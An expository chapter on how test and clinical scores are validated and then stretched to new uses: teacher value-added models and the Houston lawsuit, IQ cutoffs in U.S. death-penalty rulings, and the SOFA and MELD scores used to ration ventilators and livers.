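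A gap between two tests does not prove inflation. If a state teaches material that NAEP leaves out, real progress on that material will appear only on the state's test. Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, though this lowers every year's scores and affects the trend only if their effort changes. The comparison is most convincing when the two tests cover much the same material, as Koretz believed they did in Kentucky.

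According to Education Week (1998), reviewers of the Kentucky programme wrote in a draft report that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without a change that would have delayed the teachers' money by at least two years. Some educators feared that the programme would lose its credibility because of the delay. The reviewers did not recommend scrapping the test. NAEP was still used for its original purpose, describing what the country's pupils know, and that inference held up well enough for researchers to use NAEP to check the results of other tests.

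### How a value-added model works

A school's scores can also change simply because this year's fourth graders are different children from last year's. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* contrasts such year-on-year changes with Tennessee's approach, which measured how much the same pupils gained between the end of one grade and the end of the next. Value-added models refine this approach and apply it to individual teachers. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, describes a typical one, which works roughly as follows.

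1. Predict each pupil's score from past scores and, in some models, from characteristics such as poverty or disability.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the pupil's residual. A pupil with a predicted score of 70 and an actual score of 74 has a residual of +4.
3. Average the residuals of all the pupils in a teacher's class. If pupil $i$ has score $A_i$ and predicted score $\hat{A}_i$, the average for teacher $j$, who has $n$ pupils, is

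$$\bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(A_i - \hat{A}_i\right)$$

4. Combine several years if possible, and pull the result towards zero to allow for chance. This final figure is the teacher's estimated value-added.

The third step is the questionable one, because it attributes to the teacher everything that the prediction missed. Some of this is luck. Suppose that pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that teachers' true effects have one of 1.5 points, and that residuals vary from pupil to pupil by 5 points. In a class of 25, the individual luck averages out to $5/\sqrt{25} = 1$ point. Add another point for accidents that affect the whole class, such as a dog barking outside on the day of the test, and the noise in one year's figure is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$ points. That is almost as large as the real differences between teachers. The share of the variation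 in teachers' figures that reflects true effects is

$$\frac{1.5^2}{1.5^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.53$$

so the fourth step would turn a class average of +3 points into an estimate of about +1.6. Three years of data raise the share to 0.77.

In *Error Rates for Measuring Teacher and School Performance Using Value-Added Models*, Schochet and Chiang (2010) simulated schemes that single out unusually weak or strong teachers. The false alarm and miss rates were each about 35% with one year of data and about 25% with three years.

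Extra years of data do not remove bias. If a principal always gives one teacher the most disruptive children, and the model has no measure of disruptiveness, the teacher will look worse than she is every year. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) makes this point and also reports that most studies attribute only 1 to 14% of the variation in pupils' scores to differences between teachers. It adds that the models generally establish correlation, not causation, and that rankings can change substantially with a different model or test. The association did not oppose value-added models, but it asked users to report the precision of every estimate. It considered the models useful for comparing teacher training programmes, because averaging over many teachers makes the estimates more stable.

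The association also reported some evidence supporting the models. In a few studies, researchers assigned teachers to classes at random, so principals could not give some teachers easier pupils. A teacher's value-added from the previous year still predicted the new class's gains, but only weakly, with correlations generally below 0.5. All of this evidence came from districts where little depended on the scores. *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models* (2014), by researchers in the field, responded that some of the issues were already largely resolved.

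### Value-added and pupils' later lives

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) linked the school records of about a million children with federal tax records. Having a teacher one standard deviation better in value-added for a single grade raised a pupil's chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3%, even though the effect on later test scores faded quickly. If high value-added came only from coaching for the test, it should not have produced these benefits in adulthood.

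These effects are small for one pupil but add up to a large one for a class. Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise the lifetime income of a class by about $250,000 in present value. If the district has to identify the teacher from three years of noisy scores, the gain falls to $185,000, still about ten times the cost of compensating teachers for the added risk to their jobs. They also found that only 3.2% of elementary mathematics teachers with estimates in the bottom 5% were really above the median. This is compatible with Schochet and Chiang's high error rates, because luck puts many teachers near a cutoff on the wrong side of it but seldom moves a good teacher to the bottom.

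This is far better evidence than most tests have for extrapolating from score gains to lasting benefit. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and drew different conclusions. Chetty and colleagues had relied partly on teachers' moves between schools and grades. If value-added is unbiased, scores in a grade that gains a better teacher should rise by as much as the teacher's estimate predicts, which is a slope of 1. Rothstein found a slope of 1.03. But when better teachers arrived, their pupils' scores also tended to be higher in the previous year, before those teachers had taught them. That slope was 0.144 when it should have been zero, apparently because the pupils were changing along with the teachers.

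After adjusting for this, Rothstein put the slope at around 0.85. He estimated that the variance of the bias was 10 to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. The estimated benefits in adulthood shrank by 33 to 80% when he controlled for differences between pupils, and the estimates based on teachers' moves were no longer distinguishable from zero. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected his criticisms of their methods in a reply also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. Both sides find that value-added is informative about a teacher's effect on test scores, but they disagree much more about the effect on pupils' adult lives.

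Neither side has data that can settle whether schools should dismiss teachers based on value-added estimates. The school records that Chetty and colleagues used end in 2009, and little depended on the estimates in those years. The researchers warn that teachers who know their jobs depend on the scores may teach to the test or cheat, which would weaken the link between the scores and students' later earnings. They suggest repeating the study in a district that uses value-added to evaluate teachers, and comparing value-added with principals' judgments and classroom observation. Until someone does this, the inference from value-added scores to dismissal decisions rests on evidence from a setting where no such decisions were made.

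### The Houston lawsuit

From the 2011–12 school year, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a value-added formula from SAS, a software company. Through 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal. SAS's software divided each teacher's estimated effect on test scores by its standard error, and the district took a result of −2 or lower as a sign that the teacher was ineffective. If the estimates are otherwise sound, an exactly average teacher has about a 2% chance of such a result in any year. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, and the share of them who left rose from 20.3% to 25.0% over three years.

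The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. SAS treated the formula as a trade secret and did not disclose it to the teachers or the district, and the district did not audit the scores. The union's expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also refused to recalculate individual teachers' scores, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's results.

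The district asked the court to end the case, but in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith let one claim go forward, that the district was denying teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested. Houston's teachers similarly could not check their scores for even a typing error. In Kane's terms, the scoring inference had failed because nobody outside SAS could confirm that the company had calculated the scores correctly.

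Smith ruled against the teachers on the separate question of whether the scores measure good teaching. Under the law, a policy need only be a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and governments may use "blunt tools". The union's own expert had agreed there was good evidence that teachers' scores correlate with their effect on test results. A use can therefore be constitutional without much of a validity argument. SAS had stated in *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) that its models largely follow the statisticians' recommendations, but the teachers had no way to confirm this for their own scores.

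The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. Loewus reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores to dismiss teachers. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, expected the settlement to end such dismissals in Houston altogether, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

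### The federal retreat

In November 2015 the AERA (2015) statement on value-added models warned of the models' scientific and technical limitations in evaluating educators. A month later Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The new law kept the annual tests but let states design their own systems for judging schools, as long as they included at least one measure other than test scores and graduation rates. States still have to identify their weakest schools, including the bottom 5% of those that receive federal money for poor pupils, and see that they improve.

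The Act also bars the federal education secretary from dictating how states evaluate teachers. It does not forbid states to use value-added scores, but a state that still relies on them can no longer cite a federal condition as the reason. Under the rule in the *Standards*, the state must supply the missing evidence.

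## IQ scores as a legal cutoff for execution

In Houston, a teacher could lose a job over a score of −2. Several American states have used a score on a different test, an IQ of 70, as a cutoff for deciding whether they may execute a convicted murderer.

IQ tests began in schools. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published a series of short tasks for finding pupils who could not keep up in ordinary classes and needed special teaching. Binet thought the result described how a child was doing at the time, and he objected to treating intelligence as fixed. If the test picked out the wrong child, a teacher could notice and the school could reverse the decision.

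Modern IQ tests compare a person with a sample of people the same age, whose results are called the test's norms. Publishers set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 15. A score of 70 is therefore two standard deviations below average, and on a bell curve about 2.3% of people score lower. Clinicians have long used a score of about 70 as one sign of intellectual disability.

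### Atkins and the three-part definition

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that executing people with intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. The majority reasoned that such people are less culpable and harder to deter because they are less able to learn from experience and control their impulses, and that they are more likely to confess to crimes they did not commit. Daryl Atkins had scored 59 on an IQ test, although the state's expert considered him to be of at least average intelligence. After the ruling, a jury found that his IQ had improved and sentenced him to death again. A judge later commuted the sentence because of alleged misconduct by the prosecution.

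The justices cited a clinical definition with three parts: significantly low intellectual functioning, significant limits in adaptive functioning (the skills of everyday life), and onset in childhood. They left the states to write the legal rule, and some states set an IQ cutoff for the first part.

An IQ cutoff of 70 has no special connection with culpability. It is the score two standard deviations below the average, and the clinical cutoff has changed over time. In 1992 the main professional association in the field, now the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, raised its cutoff from 70 to a range of about 70 to 75, and in 2002 it went back to about 70. On a bell curve, raising the cutoff from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the share of people below it, from 2.3% to 4.8%.

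### A score of 71

Florida's supreme court read the state's law as a strict cutoff, so a prisoner with an IQ score above 70 could not present any other evidence of intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall, who had taken part in two murders in 1978, took nine IQ tests over 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, but Florida's rule barred him from presenting that evidence.

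A score of 71 is less exact than it looks. If the same person could take a test many times without learning from it, the results would scatter around an average, which psychologists call the true score. The typical size of the scatter is the standard error of measurement (SEM). It depends on the standard deviation of scores in the population, $\sigma$, and on the test's reliability, $r$, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. (For one year of teachers' value-added, the equivalent share in the earlier example was only 0.53.) For an IQ test with a reliability of 0.97,

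$$\text{SEM} = \sigma\sqrt{1-r} = 15\sqrt{1-0.97} \approx 2.6$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors of measurement, or about 5 points, on either side of a score, so the interval for a score of 71 is roughly 66 to 76. Someone whose true score is 69 has about a 28% chance of scoring 71 or more.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's strict IQ cutoff of 70 because it ignored the test's margin of error. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote, "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." When a score falls within that margin, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence, including evidence of adaptive functioning. By Kennedy's count, at most nine states had such a cutoff.

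Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, accused the majority of misusing the statistics. The SEM differs from test to test, and on Hall's latest test it was 2.16, for a margin of about 4 points instead of 5. With the smaller margin, a score of 71 is still within range of the cutoff of 70, but a score of 75 is not. Alito also argued that the ruling changed the burden of proof. States may require a prisoner to show that he is more likely than not to be intellectually disabled. A prisoner who scores 74 on a test with an SEM of 2 has only about a 2.5% chance of a true score of 70 or below, yet the ruling could let his claim continue.

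His arithmetic is sound as a rough guide, but the ruling only gives such a prisoner a chance to present more evidence. The burden of proof also reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. With an SEM of 2.6, a score of 71 leaves about a 35% chance that the true score is 70 or below. By the formula for inductive risk given earlier, a court deciding on that score alone should allow the execution only if it considers wrongly executing a protected person less than about 1.9 times as bad as wrongly sparing an unprotected one. A "more likely than not" standard treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

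### Norms that go out of date

The SEM covers only chance errors. IQ scores can also be too high because the norms are old. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans had been doing steadily better on IQ tests, by about 0.3 points a year, and the trend became known as the Flynn effect. A person who takes a test with old norms is competing against an earlier, lower-scoring population. If the norms are $t$ years old, the score on fresh norms would be about

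$$X_{\text{fresh}} = X_{\text{old}} - 0.3\,t$$

If the norms are 20 years old, the correction is 6 points, and a score of 74 becomes 68. The same answers put the prisoner above or below the cutoff depending on when the publisher last tested a new sample. This is construct-irrelevant variance, because the age of the norms has nothing to do with the prisoner's abilities.

The AAIDD recommends correcting IQ scores for old norms, but American courts disagree about whether to do so. The main objection is that the correction of 0.3 points a year is a population average. The rate varies between tests and periods, so nobody knows exactly how many points to subtract from one person's score. But making no correction treats the error as zero, which for a test with 20-year-old norms is probably a worse estimate than 6 points.

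Old norms also weaken one of Alito's arguments for Florida's system. He argued that the state already allowed for error, because a prisoner could submit as many scores as he liked and several consistent scores are more trustworthy than one. This is true of chance errors, but if all the tests have old norms, all the scores will be too high, and averaging them will not correct the error. The majority in *Hall* said more generally that a test with a consistent flaw can give consistent results.

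### Combining several scores

Prisoners who claim intellectual disability have usually taken several IQ tests. Bobby James Moore, who shot a Texas store clerk in 1980, had taken seven. A lower court averaged six of his scores, got 70.66 and found him intellectually disabled. The state's highest criminal court rejected five of the seven tests as unreliable and kept the scores of 74 and 78. It discounted the lower part of their error ranges because Moore might have been depressed during one of the tests.

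The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). It held that the Texas court should have considered Moore's adaptive functioning, because the range around his score of 74 reached down to 69. The justices also rejected seven questions that Texas judges used to assess adaptive functioning, such as whether the person could lie effectively. The Texas court had invented these questions without citing any medical authority, and the state did not use them outside death penalty cases.

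Neither *Hall* nor *Moore* explained how to combine multiple IQ scores. That was the issue in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, who murdered a man in Alabama in 1997 and whose IQ scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove an IQ of 70 or below. A federal judge called it a "close case", considered Smith's school records and everyday difficulties along with the scores, and ruled that Alabama could not execute him. The state appealed to the Supreme Court. According to JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025), the justices questioned the lawyers for two hours in December 2025 about how to treat multiple scores.

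Alabama offered several methods and did not insist on any of them. They give quite different pictures of Smith.

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the error range of his lowest score | 69 |
| Median score | 74 |
| Average score | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

(The first row is not one of Alabama's methods. An appeals court appeared to use it in 2023 but later denied having relied on it alone.)

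Alito preferred a composite score where the necessary data exist. A composite places the whole set of scores on the usual IQ scale. If a person takes $k$ tests, and each pair of tests has a correlation of $\rho$ in the population, the composite is

$$C = 100 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(100 - X_i)}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}}$$

Few people score this low on all five tests, so someone who does ranks lower in the population than the average of the scores suggests. Suppose each of Smith's tests had a reliability of 0.97. If the correlation between tests is 0.85, his composite is 72.9, with a 95% interval from 70.5 to 75.4. If it is 0.80, the composite is 72.3, with an interval from 69.8 to 74.8. Alito would let a court reject a claim when the whole interval lies above 70, so Smith would lose at 0.85 but could continue at 0.80. These correlations are only illustrations, but because the outcome can depend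 on them, a court using a formula would still need expert judgment about which values to put into it.

Experts also disagree about the direction of the errors. Alito cited psychologists who trust a person's higher scores more, because anxiety, poor sleep or deliberate failure can only lower a score. But practice and lucky guesses can raise a score, as the majority in *Hall* had noted, and old test norms can too. The AAIDD told the justices that when a person's scores cluster near the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them. It attributed this to regression to the mean. That explanation is odd because regression to the mean usually implies that a very low score understates a person's ability. The composite score does, however, behave roughly as the AAIDD described.

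On May 21, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without deciding it or giving a reason. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained in a separate opinion that the lower courts had never examined the methods Alabama now proposed. None of the three experts who testified, including the state's own, had used a formula to combine the scores. Four justices dissented, so The New Republic inferred a 5–4 vote. The ruling in Smith's favour stands, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* lists the treatment of multiple scores as still unresolved.

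A decision for Alabama might have affected people who have committed no crime. Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center, a legal advocacy group, told Disability Scoop that officials could have used a narrower definition to argue against giving people services (*Supreme Court Punts On Deciding How Intellectual Disability Is Defined*, 2026). The cutoff came into law from clinical practice, and officials could then have applied a court's version of it to the people for whom clinicians had devised it.

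### The case for a bright line

Professional bodies reject any rule based on IQ alone. The American Psychological Association and the AAIDD told the justices in Smith's case that a clinician must consider scores alongside other evidence of how a person functions. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, IQ scores are likewise insufficient as the only criterion. On this view, someone who scores 73 but cannot manage money, follow instructions or live alone may have an intellectual disability.

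States that want a fixed cutoff reply that it is predictable and hard to manipulate. Prisoners with the same scores are treated the same, and neither a judge's sympathies nor a persuasive witness can change the score. Legislators who write capability thresholds into AI laws have similar reasons. Alito added in *Hall* that there is no agreement about which facts matter most in judging adaptive behaviour. Smith's case is a good example, because the federal judge admitted that the outcome had largely depended on which expert she believed.

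A strict cutoff makes the rule predictable, which is valuable in a system that is supposed to avoid arbitrary death sentences, but a prisoner's score can still vary from one test to the next. The cutoff also isn't especially hard to manipulate. A prisoner facing execution has an obvious reason to do badly on an IQ test, as the Texas court observed about Moore. Repeated testing also helped prisoners under Florida's rule, because a single score of 70 or below was enough to get past the cutoff. With an SEM of 2.6, a prisoner whose true score is 73 has about a 17% chance of scoring 70 or below on one test. Over five tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one such score is about 60%, even if he tries his best every time.

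The alternative is also more structured than Alito suggests. Clinicians measure adaptive functioning with standardised tests too, and look for a result two standard deviations below average in conceptual, social or practical skills. Moore scored about that low in all three. These tests also have measurement error, so they make the judgment better informed but don't reduce it to a calculation.

Alito's better objection is that professional bodies wrote the clinical definition for decisions such as who should receive social services, where everyday skills may matter more than they do in judging guilt. The American Psychological Association acknowledged that its standards are not tailored to the death penalty. Adopting them without further argument is a case of use drift. But the cutoff of 70 comes from the same clinical tradition, so the objection applies to it as much as to the rest of the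 definition. A state that keeps the cutoff and drops the other evidence still has to show that an IQ score alone identifies the people whose culpability is too low for execution.

Agreement among experts does not guarantee protection from execution either. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reported in June that the justices had declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores on record. Experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that the law did not allow his execution, but after the Court's refusal he was likely to be executed anyway.

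## Two clinical scores given a new job: SOFA and MELD

Doctors also repurpose clinical scores to decide who gets scarce treatments. SOFA, a score for organ failure, became a way to rank patients for ventilators, and MELD, which predicted survival after a liver procedure, became a way to rank them for donor livers. Researchers checked MELD on the new kinds of patients before hospitals had to rely on it, but most of the comparable checks on SOFA came after states had written it into their emergency plans.

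### A score for describing organ failure

Vincent, Moreno and colleagues published the score in *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure* (1996), on behalf of a working group of European intensive care doctors. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the score also suited other critical illnesses, so the "S" later came to stand for "sequential".

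SOFA grades six systems (lungs, nervous system, circulation, liver, blood clotting and kidneys) from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 24. A patient on a ventilator whose lungs take up oxygen very poorly gets 4 points. A blood creatinine level of 1.3 milligrams per decilitre would add 1 point, because creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. If everything else is normal, the total is 5.

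SOFA's designers wanted to describe how a patient's complications developed, not to predict the outcome (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, *The SOFA score*, 2019). They accepted that any such measure would also be associated with mortality, and later studies confirmed that patients with higher scores were more likely to die.

That association made SOFA attractive for other purposes. Doctors now diagnose sepsis partly by a change of 2 points or more, and the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in SOFA as an outcome in exploratory trials of sepsis drugs. In a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis and lung injury, fewer of the treated patients died, but their SOFA scores showed no apparent benefit. The comparison left out patients who died, because they had no later scores, so the trial may have missed a real effect.

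### Ranking patients for ventilators

In 2020 American hospitals feared that COVID-19 would leave them short of ventilators. State plans for rationing mostly aimed to save as many lives as possible, which requires predicting who will survive. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidelines for adults in 26 states. Fifteen used SOFA and three more used a modified version. None discussed whether it had been validated.

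The states had some grounds for choosing SOFA, since studies of many kinds of patient had linked it to survival in hospital. But a rationing committee has to choose among people who all need a ventilator, and a score that can distinguish the very sick from the mildly ill may not predict which of the very sick will survive.

The plans also divided the score into tiers, with different cutoffs. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes three widely imitated schemes. New York's gave first priority to scores of 7 or below, Pennsylvania's to 5 or below and Maryland's to 8 or below. A patient with a score of 7 would therefore have been in the first tier in New York but the second in Pennsylvania.

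*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the records of critically ill patients without COVID-19. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest tier and the other put 8.9% there, and these were substantially different people. The scores themselves were also shaky, because a patient's total depended on whether the researchers used the worst reading of each variable. Lambden and colleagues write that the nervous system part of SOFA is the least accurately measured, partly because doctors cannot properly examine a sedated patient.

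### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score separates patients who will die from those who will survive. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of deaths that a score catches against its share of false alarms, for every possible cutoff. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score $S$ than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half:

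$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{died}} > S_{\text{survived}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{died}} = S_{\text{survived}})$$

Suppose two patients died, with scores of 9 and 5, and three survived, with scores of 3, 4 and 6. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died had the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

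Calibration is how closely the risk people infer from a score matches the actual rate of outcomes. If a score of 6 is taken to mean a 20% risk of death, good calibration means that about 20 of every 100 patients with that score die. SOFA has no official table of risks, but a rationing plan that uses it still assumes that the same score means the same risk for everyone.

A score can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a second group of five patients has the same outcomes as the first, but their blood chemistry adds 2 points to every score for reasons unrelated to survival. The two who died now score 11 and 7, and the survivors score 5, 6 and 8. The AUC within this group is still 0.83, because the order has not changed. But if only patients scoring below 6 get a ventilator, three people in the first group qualify and only one in the second. The extra points are construct-irrelevant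 variance, and calculating the AUC for each group would not reveal them.

### SOFA compared with age

Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports a study by Robert Raschke and colleagues at the University of Arizona. They calculated SOFA scores for 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia, using data from the 48 hours before each patient went on a ventilator, when a rationing committee would have had to decide. Nearly 60% died or went into hospice care. SOFA's AUC was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.63). Age alone did better, at 0.66 (0.62 to 0.70).

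The main reason is probably that these patients were too alike. The lungs scored 3 or 4 in 83.5% of them, while each of the other organs scored 0 or 1 in most patients. According to ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*, the researchers also noted that only three of the score's six parts were associated with death from COVID-19. Another 297 eligible patients, almost a third of the total, lacked the data for a score, which would make them hard for a committee to rank.

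In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 patients on life support in 22 Midwestern hospitals. They fitted their models in 12 hospitals and tested them in the other ten. In those ten, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, and New York's three tiers had 0.51, hardly better than chance. SOFA combined with age reached 0.62.

Calibration by age was worse still. For patients under 40, SOFA implied a mortality of 13%, but only 5% died. For those over 80 it implied 14%, and 31% died. Hermsen and colleagues proposed a combined score that counts each decade of age as 2.6 SOFA points:

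$$\text{combined score} = \text{SOFA} + 0.26 \times (\text{age} - 18)$$

A 38-year-old with a SOFA score of 8 gets 13.2, and a 78-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 19.6. The younger patient has the better outlook, but New York's tiers would give the older one priority.

An AUC of 0.62 is still poor, and accuracy is not the only consideration. Many states removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. A state may reasonably refuse to ration by age, but doing so does not make SOFA a better predictor. None of the 22 hospitals ran out of ventilators or activated its rationing plan, so these results estimate what the plans would have done.

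### The same score with different risks

Miller and colleagues studied 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and white patients in 2014 and 2015. In Pennsylvania's first tier, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died. Just above that tier, at a score of 6 or 7, the death rates were 9.4% for Black patients and 11.1% for white patients.

The kidney part of SOFA contributed to the gap. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients with the same kidney function, so they can get extra points without being sicker. Black patients in the study were almost eight years younger on average, but adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis did not remove the gap.

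To estimate the effect on rationing, Miller and colleagues raised the cutoff for Black patients until mortality was about equal among the Black and white patients who qualified, which took 2 points. By that standard, during a severe shortage, Pennsylvania's scheme would have wrongly denied first priority in 2,601 stays by Black patients, or 15.6%.

That figure probably overstates how many Black patients would lose a ventilator to someone with worse prospects. The method compares average risks across a whole tier, but raising a cutoff affects only the patients near it. The 2,601 stays, which had scores of 6 or 7, had a mortality of 9.4%, well above the 3.8% average for white patients in the first tier. The bias is real, but its effect at the cutoff is less certain, and a better comparison would be between Black patients just above the cutoff and white patients just below it.

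*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* used the same database and found AUCs between 0.767 and 0.787 in three of four ethnic groups. At many of the same scores, however, African Americans had lower mortality, a difference that checking discrimination alone would have missed. Calibration was better among the sickest patients, those with scores of 12 or more.

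The evidence from COVID-19 patients is mixed. In the ten hospitals where Hermsen and colleagues tested their models, SOFA scores implied that 13.6% of Black patients would die, and 12.0% did. Adding age lowered the prediction only to 13.4%. But *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found no significant difference between Black and white COVID-19 patients' odds of death after controlling for SOFA, age and several other factors, though its margin of error allowed for a moderate difference in either direction.

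### What SOFA-2 is for

*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, October 2025) presents a revision of SOFA based on 3.34 million intensive care stays in nine countries. The revision keeps the six organ systems and the scale from 0 to 24, but accounts for drugs and devices that doctors rarely or never used in 1996. The AUC for predicting death in intensive care rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

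Prediction was not the main aim of SOFA-2, so a small gain is not a failure. In *Rationale and Methodological Approach*, Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) present SOFA-2 as updated definitions for describing organ dysfunction, which 60 experts helped to develop. When the data conflicted with the experts' view, the project's rules put content validity ahead of predictive validity. That order is sensible for a description, but a state that wanted to forecast survival would need the reverse. An AUC of 0.79 across all intensive care patients, of whom 8.1% died, also does not show how SOFA-2 would perform among patients like Raschke's.

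SOFA cutoffs also don't carry over to SOFA-2. A ventilated patient with an oxygen ratio of 90 (the pressure of oxygen in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied) gets 4 points for the lungs on SOFA but 3 on SOFA-2. Keeping a cutoff requires linking, a statistical procedure that relates scores on an old test to scores on its replacement. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* notes that the original SOFA-2 report left the relationship between the two totals unclear. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis*, the developers also had not specifically evaluated the new score in patients with sepsis, although doctors use a change in SOFA as part of diagnosing it.

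### MELD before and after 2002

MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, was a prediction tool from the beginning. In portal hypertension, pressure rises in the vein that carries blood to the liver. Doctors can relieve it by placing a small tube through the liver, but some patients die soon afterwards. In 2000, Michael Malinchoc and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic used data from 231 patients at four American hospitals to build a model that predicts survival after this procedure, and tested it on 71 patients in the Netherlands.

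The model used three blood tests and the cause of the liver disease. The cause added little, and the version for transplants left it out:

$$\text{MELD} = 3.78\ln B + 11.2\ln I + 9.57\ln C + 6.43$$

Here $B$ is bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver removes from the blood; $I$ measures how slowly the blood clots; and $C$ is creatinine. With $B = 4$, $I = 1.8$ and $C = 1.5$, the score is about 22.

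American transplant officials were looking for such a measure because the existing system relied partly on doctors' subjective assessments of symptoms and on waiting time. But patients who have a tube placed in the liver are only a small, selected group of those who need a transplant. Patrick Kamath and colleagues, also at the Mayo Clinic, therefore tested the model on four other groups of patients and published the results in 2001. Russell Wiesner and colleagues then tested it on candidates from the national waiting list.

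| Patients | Number | AUC for death within three months |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital with failing livers | 282 | 0.87 |
| Outpatients with cirrhosis | 491 | 0.80 |
| Patients with primary biliary cirrhosis | 326 | 0.87 |
| Cirrhosis patients from the 1980s | 1,179 | 0.78 |
| Candidates on the US waiting list | 3,437 | 0.83 |

Among patients on the waiting list, the score doctors had been using reached only 0.76. Mortality also rose with MELD, from 1.9% for scores below 9 to 71.3% for scores of 40 or more. Wiesner's study appeared in 2003, after the policy changed, but its patients had joined the list before the change.

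The United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the American transplant system, adopted MELD in 2002 to give livers to the sickest patients first. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* credits the new system with reducing deaths on the waiting list. The extrapolation was comparatively modest, because MELD had already predicted death within months in people with liver disease, and the new rule used it to make the same prediction for a wider group. MELD still could not show who would gain the most years of life from a transplant, which would have required a different study.

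### Repairing MELD

Researchers later found that candidates with low blood sodium died more often than their MELD scores suggested. In 2008 Ray Kim and colleagues derived a correction from 6,769 people who had joined the waiting list in 2005 and tested it on those who joined in 2006. Of 477 people in the second group who died within three months, 32, or about 7%, would have had a considerably higher score with sodium included. The version adopted in 2016, MELD-Na, was

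$$\text{MELD-Na} = \text{MELD} + 1.32\,(137-N) - 0.033\,\text{MELD}\,(137-N)$$

where $N$ is the sodium level, limited to between 125 and 137. At a sodium level of 130, a MELD score of 20 rises to about 25, but a score of 35 rises only to about 36. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* puts the resulting fall in waiting list mortality at 27%, with no effect on survival after transplant. Effective drugs for hepatitis C were spreading in the same years, so the new formula may not deserve all the credit.

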